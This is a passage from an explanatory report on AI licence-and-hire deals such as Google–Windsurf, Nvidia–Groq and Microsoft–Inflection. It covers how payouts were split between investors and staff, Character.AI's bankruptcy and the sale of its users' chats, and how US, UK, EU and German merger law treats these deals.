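If the firm buys the company, the investors convert to common shares, because 30% of $1 billion is more than the $200 million they put in. Suppose the firm instead makes a licence-and-hire deal, with $500 million in new pay for the people it hires and $500 million for the company. The company keeps $100 million and distributes $400 million. The investors agree on condition that they first get their $200 million back, and the founders and vested staff split the rest in the ratio 40 to 15.

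| Recipient | Sale | Licence-and-hire deal |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | $300 million | $200 million |
| Founders, for their shares | $400 million | $145 million |
| Staff, for their shares | $300 million | $55 million |
| Founders and staff hired, as new pay | – | $500 million |
| Company left behind | – | $100 million |

Investors get $100 million less than in a sale, but they still own 30% of the company left behind. They may also still have their liquidation preference, because under the template a dividend does not reduce it. If the company later shut down with its $100 million unspent, they could claim all of it unless the deal had changed their rights.

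If the founders receive half of the new pay, they end up with $395 million, almost the same as in a sale. The staff's total also barely changes, at $305 million, but it is divided differently. If the firm hires a fifth of the staff, who hold a fifth of the staff's options, those hired get $261 million instead of $60 million, while the rest get $44 million instead of $240 million. The people hired have to stay for several years to collect their new pay, but in most sales, staff would also have to stay to collect the unvested half of their $300 million.

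An ordinary dividend would have paid investors only $141 million and founders $188 million. The two sides therefore have $59 million to bargain over, most of which would go to the founders. Investors can veto the dividend, but the founders can threaten to leave without a deal, and a company without its team may have little to license.

Some investors now put stronger rights in the charter. EquityZen's *The Death of the "Backdoor" Exit* (2026) describes clauses that treat a licence as a liquidation event if the chief executive and key engineers move to the licensee. In the example, investors would still get $200 million under such a clause, because their 30% share of the company's $500 million is only $150 million. EquityZen also describes clauses that require a separate investor vote when executives and key staff would receive more than a set share of the money, such as 20%. These would help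 the investors more, because half the money in the example goes on new pay, so the deal would need their vote and they could hold out for closer to $300 million. EquityZen runs a marketplace for private companies' shares, so it has an interest in reassuring buyers. It does not count how many charters contain these clauses.

### How four companies shared the money

The Windsurf deal was closest to the example. According to press reports, about half of Google's $2.4 billion went to shareholders and half to pay for the roughly 40 people it hired. Investors had put in roughly $243 million, so they made several times their money. Employees who had joined within the past year had no vested shares and at first stood to receive nothing. About 200 people remained at the company, which still had a product, customers and more than $100 million in cash but had lost its founders.

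Three days later, Cognition, which makes the AI software engineer Devin, announced it was buying the rest of Windsurf. Cognition said that every employee would share in the proceeds and that it would waive the usual one-year wait and speed up vesting. Within a month, according to press reports, it laid off 30 people and offered the others nine months' pay to leave. Most of the staff got their payout from Cognition's purchase, not Google's deal. Windsurf could attract a buyer that weekend partly because it had about $82 million in annual revenue, which a pre-product lab would not have.

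Nvidia's deal with Groq was much better for staff. According to press reports, about 90% of employees moved to Nvidia, which paid cash for their vested shares and replaced their unvested ones with Nvidia stock. People who stayed at Groq also received cash for vested shares, and those with less than a year's service did not lose out. The replacement stock may explain part of the $3 billion gap between the price reported in the press and the figure in Nvidia's accounts.

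Character.AI's investors received $88 a share, about two and a half times the price in the company's previous round, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*. The company had raised $150 million at a $1 billion valuation in 2023 (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). At two and a half times the price, investors would have received about $375 million for the shares from that round.

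Inflection's investors got back slightly more than they had put in and kept their shares, according to EquityZen. That is hard to reconcile with reports that Inflection had raised about $1.5 billion, more than twice the roughly $650 million Microsoft paid. Some of the $1.5 billion may never have been cash, Inflection may have added unspent money to the payout, or Microsoft and Nvidia, which were also investors, may have accepted different terms. EquityZen also argues that the deal bypassed investors' voting rights, but Inflection's shareholders had agreed to waive their claims before Microsoft hired anyone.

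### What the companies did next

The table covers the companies from the previous section. Staff numbers are approximate and come mostly from press reports.

| Company | Business after the deal | Staff left behind | Latest known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | AI for business customers; kept Pi running | Almost none | Independent; hired a new team |
| Adept | AI agents for businesses | A third | Independent, with little public activity |
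| Character.AI | Chatbots built on open models | 100 | Bankrupt, October 2026; platform auction set for December 1 |
| Covariant | Software for warehouse robots | Three-quarters | Independent under a new chief executive |
| Scale AI | Training data and AI services | Most; about 200 jobs cut within weeks | Operating, with Meta as a large shareholder |
| Windsurf | AI coding assistant | 200 | Sold to Cognition within days |
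| Groq | Cloud service running on its own chips | A tenth | Raised $350 million at about half its earlier valuation |
| Poolside | Stopped building frontier models | Founders and staff without offers | Independent; Nvidia agreed to invest $1 billion |
| Enfabrica, Dreamer, Contextual AI | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Unclear |

Windsurf and Groq both had products that customers would keep paying for after the founders left. Inflection and Adept had relied more on the teams that trained their models, and neither is known to have returned to the frontier. A pre-product lab would probably resemble Inflection and Adept more than Windsurf. It could still have a lot of cash, but it would have no customers and would have lost the people who knew how to use the money.

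### Character.AI after Google's deal

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI in 2021 after leaving Google. Its users talk with chatbots that play characters, many made by other users. When the founders returned to Google in August 2024, they took 30 of the company's roughly 130 staff with them. Character.AI stopped developing its own models and built on open ones, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. Its general counsel, Dominic Perella, became interim chief executive. Days later, about 100 employees at a staff retreat questioned him about the company's future, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Founders Jump Ship for Big Tech, Leaving Colleagues Stranded* (2025).

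The deal left Character.AI owned by its employees, according to *Character.AI Weighs Sale or New Funding Amid Legal and Cost Pressures*. They would benefit if the company recovered, but it no longer had wealthy investors with a stake to protect.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had sexualised conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, died by suicide in February 2024, six months before Google's deal. His mother sued that October, and other families followed. In one case, a chatbot allegedly encouraged a 17-year-old to self-harm and suggested that murdering parents was a reasonable response to limits on screen time. Google and Character.AI settled several of these cases in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Kentucky sued Character.AI that same month, becoming the first US state to sue a company over harm by a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’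 Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Pennsylvania sued in May over a bot that presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist.

From October 2025, the company phased out open-ended chats for users under 18. Karandeep Anand, who had become chief executive that year, also added a video feed and advertising. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) describes the company's accounts in its bankruptcy case, which show that advertising revenue rose from $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026. Subscriptions brought in another $2.8 million that month, nearly five times as much as in January 2024. But the company was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

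Character.AI had been looking for a buyer or new investors for more than a year. An investment bank approached about 28 possible partners and received only one proposal, which did not lead to a deal. The company's next banker told the court that the possible partners had liked the product but found "the litigation and regulatory overhang" too great (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*).

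In September 2026, Disney hired Anand as its first chief technology officer. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* that 66 of the 86 full-time employees at Character.AI at the end of that month accepted jobs at Disney. Disney also agreed to pay $20 million, including $7.5 million in advance, for a licence to some of the company's technology. This was in effect a second licence-and-hire deal, and it took a much larger share of the staff than Google's. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, with 18 employees and about $59.4 million in the bank.

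### The auction and the users' chats

A US bankruptcy court usually gives other buyers a chance to outbid the agreed buyer. Disney's offer set the minimum, so a rival had to bid at least $21.7 million for the licence, and Disney would receive a $700,000 fee if the rival won. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia objected that Disney would keep the staff it had hired, the fee and some legal protections even if it lost (Rijo, 2026, *Disney keeps Character.ai's ex-CEO and staff even if outbid, 8 states say*). Eight of the states called Disney's bid "a veiled attempt to buy releases", meaning promises not to sue. Microsoft had obtained similar protection from Inflection's shareholders, but a judge had to approve Disney's and creditors could object. In early November the judge indicated that he would overrule the objections to the auction rules (Rijo, 2026, *Judge to overrule 40 states'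 objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*).

Character.AI also offered its platform for sale, along with users' conversations. On November 16, a company called Smirks and Pangs agreed to pay $10 million on condition that the court allow the chats to be transferred without further consent from users (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). The company, the only publicly known bidder, was one day old when Character.AI chose it, according to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026).

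Forty-two attorneys general asked the court to reject the sale. They said it covered chats from more than 21 million US accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors, and that the company's privacy policy had told users "we do not sell personal information". Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) lists what else would be sold, including risk scores for users the company had flagged. Some users had confided in chatbots that posed as therapists or doctors.

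Jones (2026) argued in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the court should also hold back the models until it knew whether the company had trained them on data it had no right to use. Jones accepted that the assets would lose value in the meantime. The company was losing $8 million or more a month, so a long investigation could have used up much of the money available to creditors, including families and states with claims against the company. But a court can't easily restore users' privacy after a buyer has copied their chats, whereas it can compensate creditors for at least some of what they lose through a delay.

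Rival bids were due by November 24, with the auction to follow on December 1. Any sale needed the court's approval. If the court approves a sale that includes the chats, the buyer will own them despite the states' objections.

Creditors come before shareholders in bankruptcy, so the employees who took over Character.AI in 2024 may receive nothing for their shares. The investors bought out with Google's money are much safer. Federal bankruptcy law generally lets a trustee challenge payments made in the two years before a filing, and these investors were paid about 26 months before Character.AI's. Many states allow four years, but a challenger would still have to show, for example, that the payout left the company insolvent or with too little capital. Founders and investors can therefore take their money from a licence-and-hire deal before a court decides what the company owes the people it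 harmed.

### How far Google's deal was to blame

*A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room* (Siegler, 2026) treats the fall from a $2.7 billion deal to a $20 million one as a sign of how badly such arrangements turn out. But the two prices are a poor measure of the decline, because they were for different things. Google paid mainly for Shazeer and the research team, while Disney, which had already hired most of the staff it wanted, bought a licence to part of what remained.

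A better reason to blame Google's deal is that Character.AI lost the people who had built its models and became one of many companies running chatbots on open models. It also lost the founders who might have persuaded investors to fund it through the lawsuits. Monthly users fell from about 20 million in 2025 to 12 million in 2026, although the ban on open-ended chats for minors probably accounts for some of the drop.

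On the other hand, revenue kept growing for two years after the founders left, and the death that led to the first lawsuit came before the deal. Potential buyers reportedly objected to the company's legal problems, not its technology. That account comes from the company's banker, who wanted the court to approve a quick auction, so he or she had a reason to stress how hard it was to find a buyer.

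The lawsuits are also only part of the explanation. In August 2026, the company had revenue of $5.3 million and lost $8 million to $9 million, which implies costs of about $14 million. According to Rijo, compute made up 45% of costs. If that share applied in August, the company spent at least $6 million on compute alone, more than its revenue. Koebler reports that the business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems. Many AI companies lose money on this scale, but their investors keep funding them.

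The most likely explanation is that Character.AI was already unprofitable, the lawsuits deterred potential investors, and Google's deal had left it with fewer ways to recover. If the founders had stayed, the company would still have faced the lawsuits and would also have had to pay to train its own models. It might have raised another round, but there is no evidence in the record that it would have become profitable. Disney's hiring then made an independent recovery almost impossible, though by then it also gave most of the staff jobs to move to.

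### What founders owe their staff

In Delaware, founders who serve as directors owe a duty of loyalty to employees who own shares, but not to employees as such. Most start-up staff hold options and don't become shareholders until they exercise them. Staff with unvested equity usually have to rely on a contract clause, if they have one, that speeds up vesting when another company buys their employer. A licence-and-hire deal may not trigger such a clause, for the same reason it may not trigger investors' preference.

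Even shareholders can find it hard to win compensation. When Trados, a software company, was sold, managers received bonuses while common shareholders got nothing. In 2013, a Delaware judge found that the directors had followed an unfair process but ruled for them because the common shares had been worth nothing before the sale.

Founders negotiate their own new jobs while the company negotiates its licence fee, and the same firm pays for both. In the earlier example, the founders receive 73 cents of every extra dollar the company distributes after investors have taken back their $200 million. They would prefer that dollar as pay only if they personally got more than 73 cents of it. If the payout is below $200 million, investors take all of it, so founders gain nothing from a higher licence fee. Founders therefore have the most reason to favour their own pay when the company is doing badly,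 which is also when its staff most need someone to bargain for them.

After the Windsurf deal, the venture investor Vinod Khosla publicly criticised the company's founders for leaving their team behind and said he would not work with them again. Founders can sometimes reasonably argue that nobody can make them stay, and that a deal that pays vested staff something may be better than letting the company run out of money and pay them nothing. This argument is weaker for Windsurf, which had growing revenue and found another buyer in three days.

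### Shares in place of salary

Many people accept lower pay at a start-up because they will share in the proceeds if another company buys it. Licence-and-hire deals make that equity less valuable to anyone the hiring firm is unlikely to want. Suppose an employee has options on 0.1% of the start-up in the example, and half of them have vested. Ignoring the cost of buying the shares, those options are worth $1 million in the sale but only about $182,000 in the licence-and-hire deal.

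If the employee expects a 10% chance of a $1 billion sale and nothing otherwise, the options are worth $100,000 on average. If half of those sales became licence-and-hire deals that left the employee behind, the average would fall to about $59,000. The start-up would have to offer roughly 70% more options, or a higher salary, to make up the difference. Start-ups could then find it harder to recruit the engineers, salespeople and support staff who turn research into a business. Leading researchers might instead find start-ups more attractive, because these deals can pay the people hired far more than their shares would have earned.

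The deals so far don't show this happening. Groq's staff did well, and Windsurf's ended up doing better than they had expected on the first day. Buyers and founders who want to hire again have a reason to treat staff fairly, and the anger over Windsurf may have influenced Groq's terms five months later. But Nvidia wanted nearly everyone at Groq, so it had to offer nearly everyone good terms. Firms that want only 20 or 40 people have less reason to be generous to the rest.

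Employees could protect themselves by asking for a contract clause that speeds up vesting if the founders and a set share of the technical team move to a company that licenses the start-up's technology. The clause would cost the start-up nothing unless such a deal took place. A senior engineer with several offers might get one, but a junior employee would probably need the company to offer it to everyone.

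## When a licence and a set of job offers count as a merger

Staff and investors can lose out in a licence-and-hire deal because their contracts assume that a buyer will take over the whole company. Merger law often makes a similar assumption. A competition authority can review a deal only if it counts as a merger and passes a size test, and each jurisdiction has its own rules for both. Authorities in Britain, the European Union and Germany all concluded that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, but only the British authority had the power to review it, and it let the deal stand.

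### The United States looks for shares and assets

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before a large acquisition of voting shares or assets. In 2026 the threshold is $133.9 million. Deals of up to $535.5 million require notice only if the two companies are also large enough, as a technology giant and a start-up holding the cash from a big funding round usually are.

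Lawyers first check whether one company is buying voting shares in the other. Most licence-and-hire deals involve none. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, but according to press reports those shares carry no votes, so the purchase did not trigger a merger filing. Nvidia's planned $1 billion investment in Poolside is large enough to require a filing, unless the shares are non-voting or an exemption applies.

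Next, they ask whether the firm is acquiring assets. An exclusive licence can count if it lets the licensee stop everyone else, including the owner, from using the technology, because the owner has then given up roughly what it would in a sale. The FTC has a formal rule along these lines for drug patents, and its staff have long taken a similar view of exclusive licences in other industries. A non-exclusive licence lets the owner keep using the technology and license it to others, so the authorities do not normally treat it as an acquisition.

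A company does not own its staff, and each of them can turn down the new job. Pay for the people hired therefore adds nothing to the value of the deal for notification purposes, even when it is larger than the licence fee. Microsoft formally had nothing to notify, though it reportedly paid Inflection nearly five times the 2026 notification threshold. If the $620 million licence had been exclusive, Microsoft would probably have had to file.

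An FTC rule limits how far companies can exploit these categories. If they use a "device" to avoid notification, the authorities ignore the device and apply the Act to the substance of the transaction. For example, if a firm splits a $200 million purchase of assets into two $100 million purchases only to avoid notification, the authorities can treat the two as one.

A licence-and-hire deal is harder to catch this way. The authorities would have to show that the parties chose the form to avoid notification and that the firm had in substance acquired shares or assets. A company may lawfully choose a form that needs no filing if it wants what that form provides. Emails about how to escape review, or an abandoned plan to buy the whole start-up, would help prove an intent to avoid notification, but the authorities would still need to identify an asset the firm had acquired.

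Section 7 of the Clayton Act applies whether or not the parties have to file a merger notification. It prohibits acquisitions of shares or assets whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", and it sets no minimum value and no deadline for a challenge. In 1949 the government sued the chemical company DuPont over General Motors shares that DuPont had bought three decades earlier, and eventually won. Courts have read "assets" broadly. In 1960 a federal judge held that the word could cover an exclusive licence to distribute a studio's old films on television.

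Courts have not settled how to treat a non-exclusive licence combined with the hiring of a team. The government would also have to prove likely harm to competition, which it does not have to do in a case about a missed filing.

### Britain looks for activities that have moved

Under the UK's Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA can review a deal if two "enterprises" have ceased to be distinct and the deal meets a size test. For a completed deal, the CMA normally has four months from completion or from the news becoming public, whichever is later. Companies don't have to notify the CMA of deals, so it looks for them itself, and its intelligence staff picked out this one.

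An enterprise is all or part of the activities of a business. It does not have to be a separate company, and the Act sets no minimum size. In a 2015 case about SeaFrance, a cross-Channel ferry company that had gone into liquidation, the Supreme Court distinguished an enterprise from "bare assets", which a firm could have put together itself by buying equipment and hiring people on the open market. Eurotunnel had bought SeaFrance's ships, and a workers' cooperative connected with the purchase had hired many of its former crew. The court upheld the CMA's finding that the ships and crew amounted to an enterprise, even though the ferries had stopped running months before the sale.

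Microsoft argued that it had acquired only bare assets, because each employee had decided individually whether to move and Inflection still owned Pi and all its technology. It also said that Inflection's consumer and business products were inseparable, since Inflection needed business sales to pay for the free chatbot, and that this combined business had not continued inside Microsoft.

The CMA did not dispute that people had moved under new individual contracts, but it gave more weight to the result. It found that Microsoft had gained more than it could have by recruiting engineers separately, because the team already shared projects, priorities and ways of working, and could start on Microsoft's products at once. The team also kept developing consumer AI, now for Copilot. The CMA considered this enough continuity to conclude that at least part of Inflection's business had come under Microsoft's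 control.

The CMA also said, though it did not need to, that acquiring the core team and its know-how would have been enough without the licence. The licence and Microsoft's access to computing clusters only reinforced that conclusion. This is the most important part of the decision for later deals, because it means a firm could not avoid UK review just by leaving out the licence. No court has tested this reasoning, and Microsoft had little reason to appeal against a decision that cleared the deal.

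The decision also leaves unclear where ordinary recruitment ends and a merger begins. OpenAI hired four of Thinking Machines' founding team during 2026, and nobody would normally call that a merger. The CMA gives no number or percentage of staff at which hiring becomes the acquisition of an enterprise. It looks at each case as a whole, so companies cannot easily evade the test or predict its result.

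### How Inflection passed the UK's size test

Inflection's UK sales were too small for the turnover test, which then had a £70 million threshold, so the CMA used the share of supply test. This required both enterprises to supply the same kind of product or service in the UK and together account for at least 25% of it, with the deal adding to the larger one's share. The CMA has wide discretion over how to measure share, and chose visits to chatbot websites in February 2024, the month before the deal. Microsoft, OpenAI and Inflection together had between 60% and 70% of visits, of which Pi contributed no more than 5%.

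The deal met the threshold only because the CMA counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's. Copilot and Pi each had at most 5%, so together they would have fallen far short without it. The CMA considered that Microsoft's 2019 investment had given it "material influence" over OpenAI, the weakest form of control that UK merger law recognises. An identical deal by a firm with a minor chatbot and no such partner would not have met this version of the test.

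A lab without a product has no website visits to count, but the CMA can use other measures, including the number of employees. In 2019 it relied partly on UK staff and patents to review Roche's purchase of Spark Therapeutics, whose competing haemophilia treatment was not yet on sale.

The rules have also changed since the Inflection decision. In January 2025 the turnover threshold rose to £100 million. The CMA can now also review a deal if one company has at least a 33% share of supply and more than £350 million in UK turnover, and the other has some connection with the UK, even if the two don't sell the same thing. This would make it much easier to review a deal between a technology giant and a London lab with no product, though the CMA would still first have to find that an enterprise had moved.

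### Why the CMA cleared the deal

According to the CMA's *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024), the regulator invited comments in April 2024, opened its first-phase investigation on July 16 and announced its decision about seven weeks later, on September 4. It would have started a longer investigation if it had found a realistic prospect of a substantial lessening of competition, which is a fairly low bar. It found no such prospect in consumer chatbots or in the models they run on.

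Pi ranked tenth among the 14 chatbots in the data and was much smaller than the ninth. Its traffic barely grew between January and April 2024, while traffic to many rivals grew quickly. Inflection's model did about as well as competitors' on standard tests, so the company tried to set Pi apart through emotional intelligence. Nobody had an objective way to measure emotional intelligence, and several competitors said other chatbots had it too. Microsoft tracked a range of rivals in its internal documents but seldom mentioned Inflection. One potential business customer told the CMA it saw nothing distinctive in Inflection's model.

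The CMA had much less evidence about what Inflection might have become. It acknowledged that market shares show little about a market where companies constantly launch new products, and that rivals, and Microsoft in its own documents, rated Inflection's team highly. But Inflection had struggled to turn that talent into users, and the CMA thought competitors could copy most of Inflection's planned features. Clearing the deal on this evidence was reasonable. However, the CMA examined competition for chatbot users and model customers, not competition to employ researchers, so its decision doesn't settle whether such deals do harm by leaving fewer independent teams.

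### Seven referrals and a court ruling

Under EU law, a merger is a "concentration", which means a lasting change in who controls all or part of a business. The deal must also meet turnover thresholds. Even the lower of the two sets requires, among other things, that at least two of the companies each have more than €100 million in EU sales. A large firm's deal with a single pre-product lab cannot meet this requirement, however much the firm pays.

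The European Commission considered the Inflection deal a concentration. It said Microsoft had obtained everything necessary to take over Inflection's position in AI models and chatbots, in a statement reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2024). The Commission also relied on Inflection's announcement that it would turn to its AI studio business, which built AI for corporate customers. It took this change as a sign that the old business had left with the team. In Britain, Microsoft had cited the same studio business as evidence that Inflection's activities had stayed with Inflection.

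The deal met none of the EU's turnover thresholds, and nobody had notified it in any member state. But Article 22 of the EU's merger regulation lets member states ask the Commission to examine a deal below those thresholds if it affects trade between them and threatens competition on their territory. The Commission invited such requests in July 2024, and seven member states made them.

On September 3, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on another deal, the purchase of GRAIL by Illumina, a US maker of gene-sequencing machines. GRAIL was developing a blood test for cancer and had no sales in Europe. The Commission had accepted referrals from countries that could not review the purchase under their own laws. The court held that such countries have no right to refer a deal. According to The Star's *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says* (2024), the judges also said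 that the Commission could not encourage national authorities to send it such cases. All seven countries withdrew their requests over Inflection, and on September 18 the Commission announced it would take no decision.

The Dutch competition authority (ACM) was among those that withdrew. In *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft*, the ACM said that Microsoft might have eliminated an innovative new competitor and that Pi's user base had grown substantially in a short time. That growth is hard to reconcile with the flat traffic the CMA found, though Pi may have grown quickly after its 2023 launch and then stalled. The CMA had usage data and both companies' internal documents, so its account is the better evidence, but the ACM's point was that it could not investigate the deal.

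The ACM wants a "call-in power", which would let it examine selected deals below its thresholds and refer them to the Commission if they affect competition across Europe. Some member states already have one. Italy used its power in 2024 to refer Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software manages AI chips, and the Commission cleared the purchase that December. Under the Illumina ruling, the Commission can therefore still review a small deal if a member state with jurisdiction over the deal refers it.

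European authorities have other tools, though none replaces a merger review. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires companies it designates as "gatekeepers", including Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, to tell the Commission about planned concentrations in the digital sector. The Act does not let the Commission block them, and Nvidia is not a gatekeeper. Authorities can also challenge an acquisition afterwards as an abuse of a dominant position, but they have to prove that the buyer was dominant.

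### Why Germany could not review it either

Germany has a merger-control threshold for companies that are valuable before they earn much. It applies when the price exceeds €400 million and the target has substantial operations in Germany. The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, concluded in *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) that Microsoft had in effect taken over Inflection by hiring its staff and obtaining rights to use its key technology. The deal was worth more than €400 million, but Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had too few German users to meet the second condition, so the authority closed the case.

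This was a change of position for the Bundeskartellamt, which until recently had not considered itself able to deal with direct hiring under merger law, according to *Microsoft/Inflection*, a post on Wolters Kluwer's competition law blog. *Taking over employees can be subject to merger control* (2024), by the law firm Clifford Chance, notes that when a buyer acquires only some assets, authorities normally count only the turnover from those assets. The Bundeskartellamt presumably counted all of Inflection's turnover because it thought the staff and agreements made up the company's whole competitive potential. If a firm hired half a team, the authority might have to decide which sales to attribute to that half.

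Andreas Mundt, the authority's president, has proposed lowering the price threshold to €300 million, according to the law firm Noerr. That would have made no difference to Inflection. He also suggests considering a company's potential or future operations in Germany, which could have made a difference. This test would also suit pre-product labs better, but companies would find it harder to tell in advance whether they had to notify. Noerr puts the number of cases under the existing price threshold at about 130, mostly in technology and pharmaceuticals.

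### Taking the Inflection contract apart

The Inflection deal was an easy case for regulators in one respect, because almost the whole team moved and the companies signed several contracts with each other. Each row of the table after the first removes one more of those features. Only the first row reflects findings by the British, EU and German authorities. The rest are inferences from their reasoning and from the US rules.

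| Version of the deal | US notification | US Clayton Act | UK "enterprise" test | EU and German definitions of a merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As signed | Not on its face | Arguable | Met | Met, but too small to review |
| Without the licence | No | Weaker | Probably met | Doubtful |
| Also without the waiver | No | Very weak | Arguable | Unlikely |
| Also with only half the staff | No | Very weak | Depends on which half | Unlikely |

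Without the licence, access to computing clusters would be the only part of the deal that resembles property, which would weaken a US case more than the others. In Britain, acquiring the team is enough for a merger, at least on the CMA's reading. The Commission and the Bundeskartellamt relied on the technology as well as the people, so they might have decided differently without it. In Germany, the reported payment to Inflection would also fall from $650 million to $30 million, far below the €400 million threshold, unless the authority counted the credit line or the staff's pay. Microsoft could have kept the price up by paying more for the waiver, since the two companies chose how to divide the payment between the waiver and the licence.

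Without the waiver, the deal looks more like aggressive recruitment. Microsoft's enlarged loan and promised technical support would still suggest that the companies had coordinated. Without those as well, an authority would have only the job offers and their result. US courts have recognised a separate claim for "predatory hiring", but it requires showing that a firm hired people to keep them from a rival rather than to use their skills. Microsoft put Inflection's team in charge of its consumer AI products, so such a claim would probably have failed.

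If Microsoft had hired only half of Inflection's staff, whether the deal counted as a merger in Britain would have depended on who moved. Microsoft could still have acquired part of Inflection's activities by hiring the founders and the people who built the models. If it had hired a random half, both companies would have had gaps, and the CMA would have struggled to show that any activity had continued.

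Several later deals raise this difficulty even though they included a licence. Google hired only a minority of the staff at Character.AI and Windsurf, and both start-ups kept serving their customers. An authority could argue that model research had moved to Google while the product stayed with the start-up, but it would need evidence that the researchers had continued the same work. The Groq deal is closer to the Inflection deal, because most of Groq's staff moved.

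If Microsoft's licence had been exclusive and the rest of the contract unchanged, Microsoft would probably have had to notify the US authorities. The number of people it hired would not have affected that duty.

### US inquiries since January 2026

In January 2026 Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told Bloomberg that the agency was beginning to look at whether companies were using acquihires to avoid merger review. In their February letter, the senators urged the FTC and the Justice Department to examine Nvidia's deal with Groq, Meta's with Scale AI and Google's with Windsurf, and to block or reverse them if they broke the law. Under the notification rules, non-exclusive licences and job offers still need no filing. Press reports in 2024 said that the FTC was already asking whether Microsoft had structured the Inflection deal to avoid review, but the agency has brought no public case.

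The Groq inquiry has gone further. Stanciuc, citing the New York Times, reports that the Justice Department opened it soon after Nvidia announced the deal in December 2025 and later sent Nvidia a formal request for information. An Nvidia spokesperson called Groq "a prime example of the American system working as designed". Stanciuc points out that the spokesperson defended the outcome but didn't address whether Nvidia chose the deal's structure to avoid scrutiny.

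Stanciuc thinks the department's main difficulty is proving that control of Groq changed hands, because a non-exclusive licence does not transfer control. This is right about Groq as a company, but a purchase of assets can be notifiable even if the buyer gains no control of the seller, and the Clayton Act covers "any part" of another company's assets. The department would still have to show that Nvidia acquired something the law recognises as an asset, and that the licence was in substance a transfer even though Groq can license the same technology to others.

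Nvidia's accounts partly support the department, because they treat the deal as the acquisition of a business. US accounting rules define a business as a set of activities and assets that can produce something of value, which is close to the UK idea of an enterprise. But the accounting treatment depends on what a company has gained, while the duty to notify depends on whether it has acquired shares or assets. The accounts also help Nvidia, because they suggest that most of the price was for people, who are not assets under the notification rules.

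Groq's later history also gives both sides an argument. Nvidia can say that Groq remained a working company and has since raised money. The department can reply that Groq's valuation halved and that it must now develop its next chips without most of the people who designed the last ones.

Even a successful case might not deter similar deals. Stanciuc reports that the department could seek fines but is unlikely to make Nvidia unwind the transaction. The maximum penalty for failing to notify is about $53,000 a day, or about $19 million for a full year, which is 0.1% of what Nvidia agreed to pay. A judge could cancel the licence but could not order engineers to return to their former employer. Neither the department nor Nvidia had announced an outcome by early December 2026.

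### An ordinary purchase by the same company

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share open AI models and data, for $12.9 billion. This is an ordinary acquisition, and Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, writes that the Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether it could use the platform to hurt rivals.

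These are questions about competition, but with Groq the department first has to establish that there was an acquisition. It is also asking about Hugging Face before Nvidia takes over, when a court could still stop the deal or the department could demand conditions, such as a binding promise to treat rivals' chips equally. Most of Groq's staff had already moved by the time the public learned of the Groq inquiry. The $12.9 billion purchase is therefore getting an earlier and more useful review than the $17 billion licence-and-hire deal.

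The comparison is imperfect. Nvidia's competitors distribute models through Hugging Face, so Nvidia probably needed to own the platform, not just hire its engineers. The department's questions also come alongside a broader investigation, begun under President Biden, into Nvidia's deals, its stakes in other companies and how it sells chips. The department might have looked closely at any large Nvidia deal. Still, Nvidia evidently thought a purchase this size could get through review. According to Stan, it is also in talks with Reflection AI, a lab it already backs, about a takeover or a larger investment.

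### The EU's new merger guidelines

The European Commission adopted new merger guidelines on December 7, 2026, replacing those from 2004 and 2008. They apply to mergers notified from January 2027. Their main elements include more attention to innovation and the Commission's first guidance on "killer acquisitions" (EUbusiness, *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities*, 2026). In such deals, a buyer may be trying to shut down a product that a rival is still developing (The Brussels Times, *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats*, 2026).

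The guidelines explain how the Commission will judge a merger once it has the power to do so, but they do not bring licence-and-hire deals under EU review. The merger regulation itself sets the turnover thresholds and defines a concentration. When the Commission published its draft earlier in the year, the law firm Pinsent Masons described the guidelines as setting out how the Commission means to interpret and apply the regulation. *Unpacking the EU’s Draft Revised Merger Guidelines*, from the law firm Houthoff, noted that the Commission can still prohibit a concentration only if it would significantly impede effective competition. If Microsoft repeated the Inflection deal in 2027, the deal would still fall below the thresholds, and the Commission would still need a referral from a country able to review it.

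If a country referred such a deal, the guidance on innovation could make the Commission's review stricter than the CMA's was. Inflection had few users but was still developing its products, and Microsoft had no plans to continue Pi. The Commission would look more closely at what the team might have built on its own. It would still have to find that that work would probably have mattered to competition, and the CMA's evidence suggests the case would have been weak.

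The guidelines also introduce an "Innovation Shield" for mergers that involve research projects or innovative start-ups and raise no competition concerns. It could make some outright purchases more predictable and so reduce the incentive to license and hire instead. The effect is likely to be small for the largest buyers, whose deals are the least likely to qualify. They also had little reason to fear a ban. For most buyers, the main burden of an EU review is the delay. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission approved more than 99% of the mergers it reviewed over the past ten years, 95% of them without conditions.

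## Whether these deals weaken competition and concentrate capability

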